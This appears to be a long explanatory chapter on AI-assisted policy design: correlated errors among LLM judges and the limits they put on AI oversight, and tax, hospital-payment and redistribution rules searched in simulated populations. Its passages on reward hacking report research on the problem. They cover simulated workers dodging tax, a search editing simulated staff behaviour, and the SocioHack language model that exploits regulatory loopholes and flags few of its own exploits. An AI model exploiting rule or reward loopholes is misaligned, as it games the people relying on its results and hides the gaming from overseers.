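Direct descent isn't needed for a judge to be biased. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also give higher marks to models that merely make similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity for multiple-choice questions, called CAPA, is

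(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if they had the same accuracies but were independent. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and spread their mistakes evenly, both would be right on 49% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on 3%, so their expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA divides the excess agreement, 0.24, by the largest possible excess, 0.48, to give 0.5. Unlike a simple correlation of errors, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

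Nine judge models then marked other models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without using an answer key. The marks had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to the judge. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble an accurate judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate.

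*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it chose the same answer itself. The paper also measures how often models make the same mistake. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%.

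Even people who think independently would agree on wrong answers more often than random errors would, because a well-written multiple-choice question contains a tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' comparisons between pairs of models are therefore more informative than the averages. On the first leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average ones. On the second leaderboard, lineage mattered more than accuracy. A shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while the same difference in accuracy added 5.

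Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong. They know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A customer who bought an adviser from one company and a simulator from the other would have had no reason to suspect that they were nearly the same model.

Both teams found that better models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues checked this with 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

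### How many votes a panel is worth

A city that draws its panel of judges from many companies may still get far fewer independent judgments than it has judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on short language puzzles, most of which asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each puzzle had answers from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. On the main set of 1,000 puzzles, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the effective-number formula for correlated judges, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

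Unanimity among the nine models was weak evidence that their answer was correct. They all agreed on 319 puzzles and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of all the puzzles, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Rewording the instructions left the correlation almost unchanged, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

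People also make correlated mistakes. By the same formula, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of puzzles, while the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5. The models were still much less diverse, but full independence would be the wrong standard for either panel.

Whether two models came from the same company was a poor predictor of whether they would err together. Pairs from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

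*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reports even stronger correlations for newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time on a standard test. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Across six leading models, pairs from different companies were about as correlated as pairs from the same company. Controlling for each question's difficulty, as measured on a group of weaker models, did not reduce the correlation.

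Combining strong models with weaker ones made a panel's judgments more independent than combining models from different companies did. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Adding these five to a panel of six leading models made it equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, up from 1.88. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, and on the same test the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. On a second test, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did best.

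These results can be consistent with those of Eisenstein and colleagues, in which a different pretraining seed made a clear difference, because the two kinds of study measure different parts of the error. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much more error two models share when they come from the same pretraining run than when they don't. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues compared models with human labels, so their correlations also include errors common to almost every model. Most likely, nearly all good models share a large amount of error, and closely related models share additional error. Choosing an unrelated adviser removes only the additional error.

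### Correlations with other causes

Forecasting seems closer to an adviser's work than grading answers is. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs. Spiro concludes that the models function as a single oracle with some noise.

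Some of the models might have read the outcomes during training, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation on the remaining 414 was 0.78, about the same as before. Leaked answers therefore don't appear to explain the result, although this check can't detect questions whose answers only one or two of the models had seen.

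A more serious problem is that Spiro measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The same outcome enters every model's error, and this alone produces a high correlation. If two forecasters knew nothing and their forecasts varied independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 when half the questions resolved as yes. The correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 are therefore weak evidence of shared reasoning, and comparing them with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters could be misleading unless those figures come from the same kind of question and calculation.

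More tellingly, Spiro found that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 points on average. Across five subject areas, the models' average bias had a correlation of 0.87 with that of the website's human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared. This fits the idea that models pick up mistakes from what people have written, though five subject areas are too few to settle it.

Multiple-choice tests can also create a false impression of shared knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the options to different letters each time. Ali looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill would explain. The strongest grouping followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the content of the question. It depended largely on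 one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" 81% of the time when the options were in their original order.

When Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements, little of the pattern remained. What remained was barely significant and came mainly from two pairs of near-duplicate models, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 at the same size. Ali tested for patterns beyond overall skill and did not measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer, so this result doesn't overturn the findings on coinciding errors. Still, a study of multiple-choice errors should rotate the options before attributing the errors to missing knowledge. Kohli's main results are safer from this problem because the models answered in words and reversing the order of the labels changed almost nothing.

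Ali also found that the set-up of an experiment can create correlations within one model. When every question in a run used the same random seed or the same worked examples, the model got groups of questions right or wrong together. Ali detected no such groups when each answer had its own seed. A simulator that generates 5,000 residents from one seed could make them agree for reasons unrelated to housing.

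### From judges to an adviser and a simulator

Replacing the assumed correlations in the city's example with measured ones gives a rough idea of how much they could affect the decision. After a search of 100 drafts, the winner was worth 68 on the city's scale, the simulator scored it at 85, and the existing scheme was worth 70. If the adviser's errors are as large as the simulator's, the shared fraction equals the correlation between their errors. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found for leading models from three companies, the adviser would on average score the winner at about 78 and recommend switching. The correlation of 0.07 between leading and small models would lower that score to about 69, and the adviser would recommend keeping the existing scheme.

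The second figure makes the small models look better than they are. They make many more mistakes of their own, so a single estimate from one could be far off, and the city would have to average several. Both figures also come from right-or-wrong verdicts on test questions, and nobody has shown that errors in rating housing policies are correlated to the same degree.

The correlation could be higher for a simulated population than for a single judge, because a simulator averages thousands of replies, which removes random variation but leaves the model's consistent errors. Suppose that single replies from two models have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.4. If the unshared part of those errors is all random variation, the average of 5,000 replies from one model would have an error correlation of 0.63 with a single judgement from the other. If the unshared part is all consistent error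 specific to each model, averaging would leave the correlation at 0.4. Real simulators presumably fall somewhere in between.

A city could estimate the figure for its own pair of models by having both rate past policies with known results. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items. That is far fewer than would be needed to guarantee a limit on the error, but still more housing schemes than most cities have evaluated. The models may also have read how well-known schemes turned out, as with Spiro's forecasting questions, which would make them seem more accurate than they would be on a new policy.

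The city could in any case learn only about ordinary drafts from past policies, whereas the search delivers an unusual one. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about a model's outputs as reinforcement learning went on, and that those with different pretraining agreed less than those that shared it. It would therefore be a useful warning if the simulator and an adviser with different pretraining disagreed more as the search went on. But all the reward models still gave high scores to the lists and the overlong summaries. The researchers found these flaws by reading the outputs and comparing them with the answers people had originally judged.

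## Tax and hospital rules searched inside simulated economies

The value of a tax or payment rule depends on how workers or hospitals change their behavior in response. A reward model, by contrast, scores one answer at a time, and nobody in the experiment is affected by the answer. Several research teams have built simulated economies whose members adapt to each new rule, then searched for the rules that score best there. The members may be neural networks trained from scratch, fixed formulas, or characters played by a language model. When a language model plays the members, it may also design the rules.

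### A tax planner trained alongside its taxpayers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game world on a grid. Four workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses that earn coins. The most skilled worker earns 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled 11.3. Each worker's score rises with its coins, by less for each additional coin, and falls with effort. Ten times per game, a planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets, and the program divides the revenue equally among the workers.

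The workers and the planner are neural networks that learn by reinforcement learning. The planner's goal is

score = equality × productivity

where productivity is the total number of coins earned, and equality runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all own the same. Compared with an economy without taxes, the trained planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product rose by about 31%.

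Training the workers and the tax-setter at the same time is unstable because each has to keep adjusting to changes in the other's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the workers without taxes, then slowly raised the maximum tax rate from 10% to 100%. They describe the method as a way to compare millions of policy designs, which makes it a far stronger search than any city would run with human panels.

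Their main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best marginal rate, meaning the tax on the next unit of income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a · e)

G is the value society puts on an extra coin for people above a given income, relative to an extra coin for the average person. The number a describes how incomes are spread around that level, and e is the elasticity, or how strongly people's incomes respond to tax rates. For example, with G = 0.4, a = 2 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a rate of 37.5%. In the simulation, the planner scored 16% higher than the Saez taxes.

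In a follow-up with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) first checked the method in an economy simple enough for the Saez formula to be correct. There the planner chose nearly the same rates as the formula. In the grid world, the planner outperformed the formula by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. When the goal was average well-being weighted towards low earners, the lead was 8% and 2%, respectively.

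The formula falls behind in the grid world because it treats each person's response to tax separately. Only the most skilled worker, a builder, earned enough to pay the second-highest rate. But raising that rate also lowered the incomes of the two least skilled workers, because the builder bought less wood and stone from them. The elasticity estimated in the ordinary way, from observed taxes and incomes, was 0.87, yet the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Using 3 instead of 0.87 in the example above would cut the tax rate from 26% to 9%.

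The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes from one tax period to the next, which reduced their total bill under both the Saez taxes and the planner's. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and the planner kept its lead despite it.

Zheng and colleagues claimed in 2021 that the approach escapes the Lucas critique because the simulated workers adjust to every new policy. That is an advantage over a model whose workers have fixed habits, but it helps a government only if real people adjust roughly as the simulated workers do.

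### Testing an AI-designed tax schedule on people

The 2020 study tested this. Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play a version of the game in groups of four. Players received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their coins and effort. Each group played under four systems in random order: no tax, US federal rates, the Saez taxes and an AI-designed schedule.

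The AI-designed schedule did about as well as the Saez taxes on equality multiplied by productivity, and the only alternative it significantly beat was having no tax. It significantly outperformed all three alternatives on a second measure, which gives more weight to the well-being of poorer players.

The planner's 16% lead in simulation therefore became a tie with people, on the measure it had trained for. Part of that drop probably reflects differences between the two tests rather than overstatement by the simulation. The trained planner adjusted its rates during the game, whereas the people faced a single fixed schedule, nicknamed "Camelback" for its shape. The researchers had picked this schedule from several AI-designed ones that matched or beat the benchmarks, and even in simulation they describe it only as competitive with Saez. They had also switched off trading because they found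 no interface for it that people could use easily. Trade linked the builder's taxes to the gatherers' incomes, so removing it probably took away much of the planner's advantage.

The second result is encouraging because the planner was not trained to improve that measure. But the main results show each measure for only one of two batches of games, so they don't replicate either finding. Zheng and colleagues also excluded 14 of the 125 games because the players earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total, which they attributed to lost connections, idle players and similar problems. Since total coins are half of the score, this rule could also have removed games in which a tax discouraged people from working.

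Human players blocked each other's access to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped other players in corners. The planner had learned its tax rates in simulations where workers never did either, so the rates could not account for this behavior.

The test could have missed a deeper error. The experimenters paid people by the same formula that the simulated workers were trying to maximize, which gave the players the workers' goals. The experiment could therefore check whether people pursue those goals as the networks do, but not whether real workers value money and free time in that way. Zheng and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend the schedule for a real economy.

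### One language model as government and taxpayers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained networks with a language model. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, plays the planner and all 100 workers. Its parameters stay fixed during a run, and it is supposed to learn from a record of earlier choices and results included in each prompt.

Every worker has a persona and a skill level, which sets hourly earnings and comes from a distribution fitted to US census data. The worker chooses how many hours a week to work, from 0 to 100, and pre-tax income is skill times hours. The program collects the taxes and returns the revenue in equal shares. In the main version, a worker's utility is

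utility = value of post-tax income − cost of hours − φ · (1 − s)

The value of income rises more slowly as income grows. The last term is new and penalizes dissatisfaction with the taxes. Llama, using the persona, sets the satisfaction flag s to 1 if it classifies the worker as satisfied and to 0 otherwise. Only dissatisfied workers incur the fixed penalty, φ.

The planner tries to maximize

social welfare = sum over all workers of (utility / pre-tax income)

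A unit of utility for someone earning $20,000 thus counts ten times as much as a unit for someone earning $200,000. This is a common way to favour the poor, but if the weights follow people's current incomes, a planner could raise its score by discouraging work. If a worker halves their hours and loses a third of their utility, their weight doubles, so their contribution to social welfare rises by a third. The share of workers in each pre-tax income bracket stayed stable in Karten and colleagues' runs, so the planner probably did not exploit this much, though a longer search might.

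A standard run of 3,000 steps allows the planner to try about 23 tax schedules. Each simulated tax year lasts 128 steps, which gives the workers time to adjust, and then the planner can move each of the seven rates by up to 20 percentage points. The prompt first encourages the planner to try varied rates and later to stay close to the best ones so far. Without the later advice, the planner reached 63.0% of the best achievable welfare instead of 84.9%. Shortening the tax year to 16 steps had a similar effect, because the planner then judged schedules before the workers had finished reacting to them.

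The planner's final schedule scored 93% higher than the 2024 US federal rates. Karten and colleagues then started from that schedule, varied the rates along a grid and kept the best result, which scored 114% higher than the US rates. This last step needed no language model, only more searching in the same population, and it raised welfare by about another tenth.

The planner's winning schedule flattened the four lowest brackets and cut the top rate by 5 points, while the grid search's winning schedule raised the rate on incomes between $192,000 and $244,000. The simulation can't show whether the grid search found better taxes or only taxes that better fit the way Llama simulates taxpayers.

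### Where a misconception about taxpayers would enter

The satisfaction flag may account for much of these gains. Language models chose the penalty φ so that taxes one bracket out of line with a worker's wishes would halve that worker's utility. If such a worker becomes satisfied, their utility doubles, even with the same income and hours. That 100% gain is about as large as the gains the study reports, though the exact effect varies between workers because the penalty is a fixed amount. One worker whom Karten and colleagues follow began some 30,000 units below the utility they would have had without the penalty, and by the end the gap had almost closed. The 93% figure combines satisfaction with income and hours, so it doesn't show how much better off the workers were materially.

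Llama's judgements of satisfaction depend on its assumptions about people. In one example, an entrepreneur earns about $180,000 and has a persona that regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. Llama rates the entrepreneur as satisfied on the grounds that they keep 68% of the next dollar they earn, above a target of 65%, and pay about 22% of their income in tax overall, below a threshold of 25%. The published persona mentions neither the target nor the threshold. If Llama supplied them, they reflect what it learned from text about business owners and taxes, and it would start from the same assumptions about what such people will tolerate when it acts as the planner.

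The simulated entrepreneur in the example is also unusually careful about tax, calculating the marginal and average rates separately. A real entrepreneur might confuse the two or react to a headline about the top rate.

A language model wrote the personas too, from demographic statistics. One is a teacher who sees taxes as a civic duty, and another is a retail clerk who lives pay cheque to pay cheque and wants low taxes for people in the same position. In the simulation, teachers stayed satisfied over a wide range of working hours, while entrepreneurs became dissatisfied above 50 hours a week. Karten and colleagues present this as evidence that the simulation captures differences between people. But a model repeating stereotypes would produce the same pattern, and an adviser from the same model family would probably rate the pattern as realistic.

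The problem is easiest to see in a version where the workers elect their planner. One candidate reasons that founders will support lower rates in the middle brackets and that teachers won't object to a small rise at the very top. Since Llama also plays the founders and the teachers, the forecast and the reaction come from the same source. (Real voters, who have tested other AI-designed rules, would break that link.)

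Karten and colleagues nevertheless make a reasonable case for the simulation as a test bed. The Saez formula needs a fixed elasticity and assumes that a change in one bracket has no effect on people in the others, whereas simulated workers can respond to a whole schedule at once. The workers also have varied motives and explain their decisions in words. Researchers can also compare the planner with economists' theory. In a version with three brackets and no satisfaction flag, where that theory should apply, a schedule based on the Saez formula beat the planner, as expected. This is a good check on how well the planner searches, but it doesn't test whether the workers are realistic.

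They list several limits: skills never change, workers adjust their hours instantly, personas only roughly reproduce the correlations between traits such as age and occupation, and nearly everything ran on one small model with 100 workers. They add that careless use could amplify faults inherited from the census data or the base model. The census data supply the workers' earning power and demographic traits, but their reactions to tax come from Llama. The experiments don't compare these reactions with those of real taxpayers, so all the gains are in simulated welfare.

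### Hospital payment rules evolved as code

In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model searches for policies but does not simulate any of the population. The simulator, Medi-Sim, contains teams of hospital staff who follow fixed formulas and respond to incentives. The hospital earns more for complex cases, so staff can report patients as sicker than they are (up-coding). They can also favour easy patients, delay expensive ones, put more or less effort into treatment, and decide who gets scarce resources.

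In the simulation, stricter audits almost eliminated up-coding but more than doubled the staff's preference for easy patients. A search that scored rules only on honest billing would have rated the audits a complete success.

Each candidate policy is a short program that sets values such as bed capacity, bonuses and the weight that staff give to money and to quality. The language model proposes edits to existing programs. The system discards invalid code, runs the rest in the simulated hospital, scores the results and keeps the promising programs for further editing. In the version most relevant here, the score rewards funds and reputation, and subtracts penalties for results that vary a lot between runs and for harms such as long waits, rejected patients, up-coding and insolvency.

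Wang and colleagues chose the winner on one set of random seeds and tested it on five others.

| Rules | Score | Patients rejected | Up-coding | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-oriented | 13.580 | 6.8% | 75.8% | 7,288 |
| Best starting program | 13.607 | 5.8% | 0% | 5,446 |
| After 200 rounds of search | 13.876 | 3.3% | 0% | 5,481 |

The best of the nine starting programs had already eliminated up-coding, though the paper credits the evolved program with this. The search then lowered rejections from 5.8% to 3.3% and slightly increased both funds and waits.

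Testing a program on new seeds runs it on new patients in the same simulator. This protects against choosing a program that won because it got an easy set of patients by chance, but not against a wrong formula for how staff behave, because every seed uses the same formula.

The search could also edit some of the formulas that govern how simulated staff respond, which no hospital manager can do. The winning program gives the staff member who reports diagnoses a 100-point penalty for exaggerating a patient's complexity by more than a small margin, and Wang and colleagues identify this penalty as the reason up-coding is exactly zero. Part of the program's success therefore comes from changing the simulated people rather than the rules they live under. This change is easy to find because the program is short and readable, but it would have been much harder to find in a neural network that had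 learned something equivalent.

When Wang and colleagues scored programs on profit alone, the search used the same formula in the opposite way. Up-coding rose from 75.8% to 80.7%, and funds grew by 0.9%.

A run of 300 rounds did no better on the held-out seeds than the run of 200. Another 200-round run, which started from only a neutral program, found nothing better than that program. The narrow programming language probably explains much of this. It allows few large changes, which limits how far a search can improve the rules and how far it can exploit the simulator.

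However, a city shouldn't assume from such a plateau that the search is finished. The longer run's score stayed flat for 197 rounds, then improved in rounds 198, 213 and 273. True value could also be rising or falling while the simulated score stays flat.

### Simulated citizens who look for loopholes

Medi-Sim's staff can game the rules only in ways its designers built in. The workers in the LLM Economist can respond to a tax schedule only by changing their hours, so they can't move income between years as the workers in the AI Economist learned to do. Simulated residents who only read and rate a housing policy can't exploit it at all, so a voucher scheme with an expensive loophole may score as well as one without.

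Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems, to study the opposite kind of citizen. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to get good outcomes under written rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. In 32 of the systems, the rules came from real regulations that authorities had later amended to close known gaps. Liu and colleagues removed the amendments and checked whether the model would rediscover the gaps.

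The model's strategies covered 61% of the known loopholes, and 91% of the strategies matched a real amendment. Another language model judged the matches, and it agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 test cases. Four other open-weight models, trained in the same way, found between 46% and 52% of the known loopholes.

Liu and colleagues still recovered 54% of the loopholes when they spent the same budget on drawing many answers from the untrained model. The models' training data may have described many of these loopholes, since all 32 sets were on the public record. The 61% could therefore be too high a forecast for a new regulation. Simulated citizens who know only the tricks people have written about would miss the others, and an adviser with similar training data would be no more likely to notice them.

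After each successful exploit, Liu and colleagues added a rule against it, but the model kept finding more in runs ten times longer than usual. Later strategies often relied on the same underlying weakness while complying with the wording of the new rule. Multiplying the scoring penalties by 20 delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many loopholes the model eventually found.

The trained model came from the Qwen family and the simulator was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so they had different developers. Liu and colleagues also found that the trained model could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. They take this as evidence that the model was exploiting the rules rather than the simulator's quirks. The match with real amendments is stronger evidence of this, because regulators had decided that those gaps were real.

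The model was much worse at recognizing loopholes than at using them. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. This is the most extreme case of shared lineage, because the same model produced the strategies and checked them. A city that asks an AI adviser to look for loopholes in a policy the adviser drafted should expect it to miss many.

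Liu and colleagues suggest using trained loophole-finders to test rules before they take effect, with human experts checking each result. They present their findings as evidence of how such exploitation arises, not as an estimate of real damage, because the simulator and its menu of actions simplify how institutions work. The method would appeal to a city because, after a search found the highest-rated policy, a second search would look for ways to abuse it.

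### Moving a policy into another model's population

The economists who tuned interest-rate rules learned the most by testing a rule from one economic model in a rival one. None of these tax and hospital studies ran the equivalent test with language models. That test would optimize a policy in a population played by one language model, then score the unchanged policy in a population played by another.

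Karten and colleagues repeated their simulation with two OpenAI models and reached 97.84% of the maximum welfare with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98.20% with GPT-4o, compared with 90.0% for Llama. They conclude that more advanced models are better at this kind of optimization. But changing the model can also change the simulated workers, and GPT-4o's workers may be easier to please or predict. The figures also don't show how GPT-4o's workers would react to the taxes that Llama designed.

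In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) also let a language model set taxes for households played by a language model. Over 120 simulated months, their planner balanced equality and productivity better than the Saez taxes, US federal rates or no taxes, and they report that it did so with two different models. This is evidence that the method works more than once, but it doesn't show whether a tax schedule designed with one of the models would suit households played by the other.

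The TaxAgent and AI Economist simulations also differ on whether taxes reduce productivity, which both studies measure by the wealth that people accumulate. The AI Economist's trained workers were always most productive without taxes. Among the TaxAgent's 50 households, the untaxed economy had the lowest productivity and equality, and unemployment above 10%. The language model may not be the cause of this difference, because the TaxAgent's economy also has changing prices, wages and interest rates, which the AI Economist's grid world lacks. Still, a planner trained in the AI Economist's economy would learn that redistribution lowers output, while one trained in the TaxAgent's would learn that it raises output.

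A partial check exists for pandemic policy. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, extended the AI Economist to US state restrictions and federal payments, using a simulator fitted to real data. They report that the resulting policies held up when the simulator over- or underestimated infection rates. This check is useful against measurement errors, but it leaves the simulator's basic assumptions unchanged, just as rerunning an interest-rate model with slightly different coefficients would.

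Rescoring a tax schedule in another model's population would take little computation. The LLM Economist's planner needs about 23 simulated tax years to find a schedule, but scoring a finished schedule takes only one. With three language models, researchers could tune one schedule to each, then run all three schedules and the US rates in every population, which would add only 12 tax years. The satisfaction penalty would have to be the same in every run, or the results would partly reflect how harsh each model's penalty was.

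If the tax schedule tuned to workers simulated by Llama lost most of its 93% advantage among workers simulated by GPT-4o, the gain came largely from quirks specific to Llama. If it kept the advantage, the taxes might really be better, or both models might misrepresent how people feel about tax in the same way.

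## Redistribution rules trained on imitated players and put to real voters

The AI Economist's tax schedule beat its main rival in simulation but only tied with it when people played the game. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had more success with a simpler economy, whose simulated players were trained to imitate recorded human play. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they used this simulation to design a rule for sharing out money, then had new participants vote between that rule and its rivals. The AI-designed rule won a majority against each one.

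### An investment game that ends in a vote

Four people play a game of ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three all receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. Each player then decides how many coins to put into a shared fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and pays it all back to the players under a redistribution rule.

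Koster and colleagues chose three rival rules from political philosophy. If the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each poorer player contributes both of their coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian (1.6 times one's own contribution) | 8.0 | 3.2 |
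| Liberal egalitarian (in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal shares encourage free riding, because players get back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute. The libertarian rule removes that temptation but leaves the initial inequality in place. The liberal egalitarian rule helps the poorer players, but here the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5. In the experiments, rich players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer, which left less for everyone.

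Each group played one game under each of two rules. Nobody explained the rules, so players had to learn them from experience. They then voted for the rule they preferred, and a rule's share of the votes set the chance that the group would play its final, paid rounds under that rule.

### Ten million simulated games

The virtual players learned from 4,809 recorded ten-round games. Each virtual player is a small neural network that keeps a memory of earlier rounds and predicts how many coins a person would contribute next. To represent voting, Koster and colleagues used a formula based on what had best predicted votes in pilot games:

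chance of voting for rule A = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 · (r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the sum, over all rounds of the game, of a player's payout from the fund divided by the coins the player received that round. If rule A pays a player one extra round's worth of coins over the game, the formula gives an 80% chance that the player votes for A.

The planner is another neural network, which takes the current round's coins and contributions as input and outputs a split of the fund. Reinforcement learning trained it to win as many virtual votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among conventional rules. Training took 10,000 updates of 1,024 games each, or about 10 million simulated games, roughly 2,000 times the number of human games used to build the simulation.

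The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who contribute less than about half their coins get almost nothing back.

### How real players voted

The study's preprint, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues' *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives both the virtual and the real players' votes. The table shows the share of votes for the AI-designed rule, with the virtual figures averaged over the five levels of inequality.

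| Rival rule | Groups of real players | Virtual votes | Real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 194 | 63.7% | 66.1% |
| Libertarian | 185 | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 436 | 51.5% | 54.5% |

(The preprint's breakdown by inequality contains slightly more votes for the last contest, which would lower the real share to 53.8%.)

The simulation underestimated the winner in all three contests, whereas selection usually produces an overstatement. The search may still have found errors to exploit. The voting formula is quite random, which pulls simulated results towards 50%. Real players also favoured the AI-designed rule over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian ones by more than their payouts and contributions could explain. Either effect could hide an overstatement of how well the rule would pay.

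The averages also hide larger errors. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the AI-designed rule won between 51.0% and 51.9% of the virtual vote at every level of inequality. It won 64.5% of the real vote when all players received 10 coins, but only 43.5% when the poorer players received 2. For the most unequal groups, the simulation predicted a narrow win, but the rule lost. Chance may explain part of that loss, because the votes came from 93 groups whose members had played the same games together.

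Koster and colleagues also tested the rule against human referees. They trained 61 former players to split the fund in three practice games with the virtual players, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New participants gave the AI-designed rule 62.4% of the votes. The referees had far less practice on the same simulation, so the result suggests that the longer search helped, although people and neural networks differ in many other ways.

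### A shared pool that can run dry

In the investment game, each round starts with fresh coins. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder problem, in which present choices affect how much is left for later. A pool starts with 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, the planner offers some of it to four players, who keep what they like and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200 and never recovers once it is empty. The pool shrinks if players keep more than about 29% of what they receive.

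The planner's score was the total number of units that players kept over the whole game. To build the simulation, Koster and colleagues recorded 303 human games under random and hand-written rules. They used these data to train a prototype planner, had people play another 234 games under it, and added those games to the training set. The virtual players therefore learned partly from how people react to the kind of rule a search produces. The researchers then trained the planner they would test.

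With 40 new groups playing under each rule, players kept about 150% more under this planner than under the best hand-written rule, which made offers in proportion to what each player had just returned. The planner also produced less inequality, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone has the same amount, approaching 1 when one person has everything) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing once never received another offer. 60% of those games lasted all 40 rounds, but none still had all four players taking part at the end. The planner typically excluded such players for one to five rounds, then drew them back in with a generous offer.

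Koster and colleagues plotted the results of virtual and real games together. The two sets of results overlapped closely under every rule in the amount players kept, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted.

They then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the planner. It splits part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, with

equal part = (pool size / 200)^22

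When the pool is 90% full, the rule splits only about 10% of it equally, and when it is half full, practically none. The researchers chose the exponent 22 by trying 101 values on the virtual players, a far weaker search than the planner's training. Yet with real groups the simple rule did about as well as the planner on the amount kept, and it was more equal. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted this result, even though those players were not trained on any data from the simple rule.

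After these experiments, the researchers retrained the virtual players on 990 human games and used these virtual players to train a second planner. In a test with 80 groups per rule, human players kept more under the second planner than under the simple rule, but inequality was higher. They rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more eager to play under it again. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but described only the planner's goal.

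The search found a rule that scored higher with real people, as intended, but they liked it less. The score counted only the units players kept, and the virtual players had no way to object to a rule they found unfair. This is the same kind of omission as the unsafe flats in the city's search. It would remain however accurately the virtual players imitated the way people play the game.

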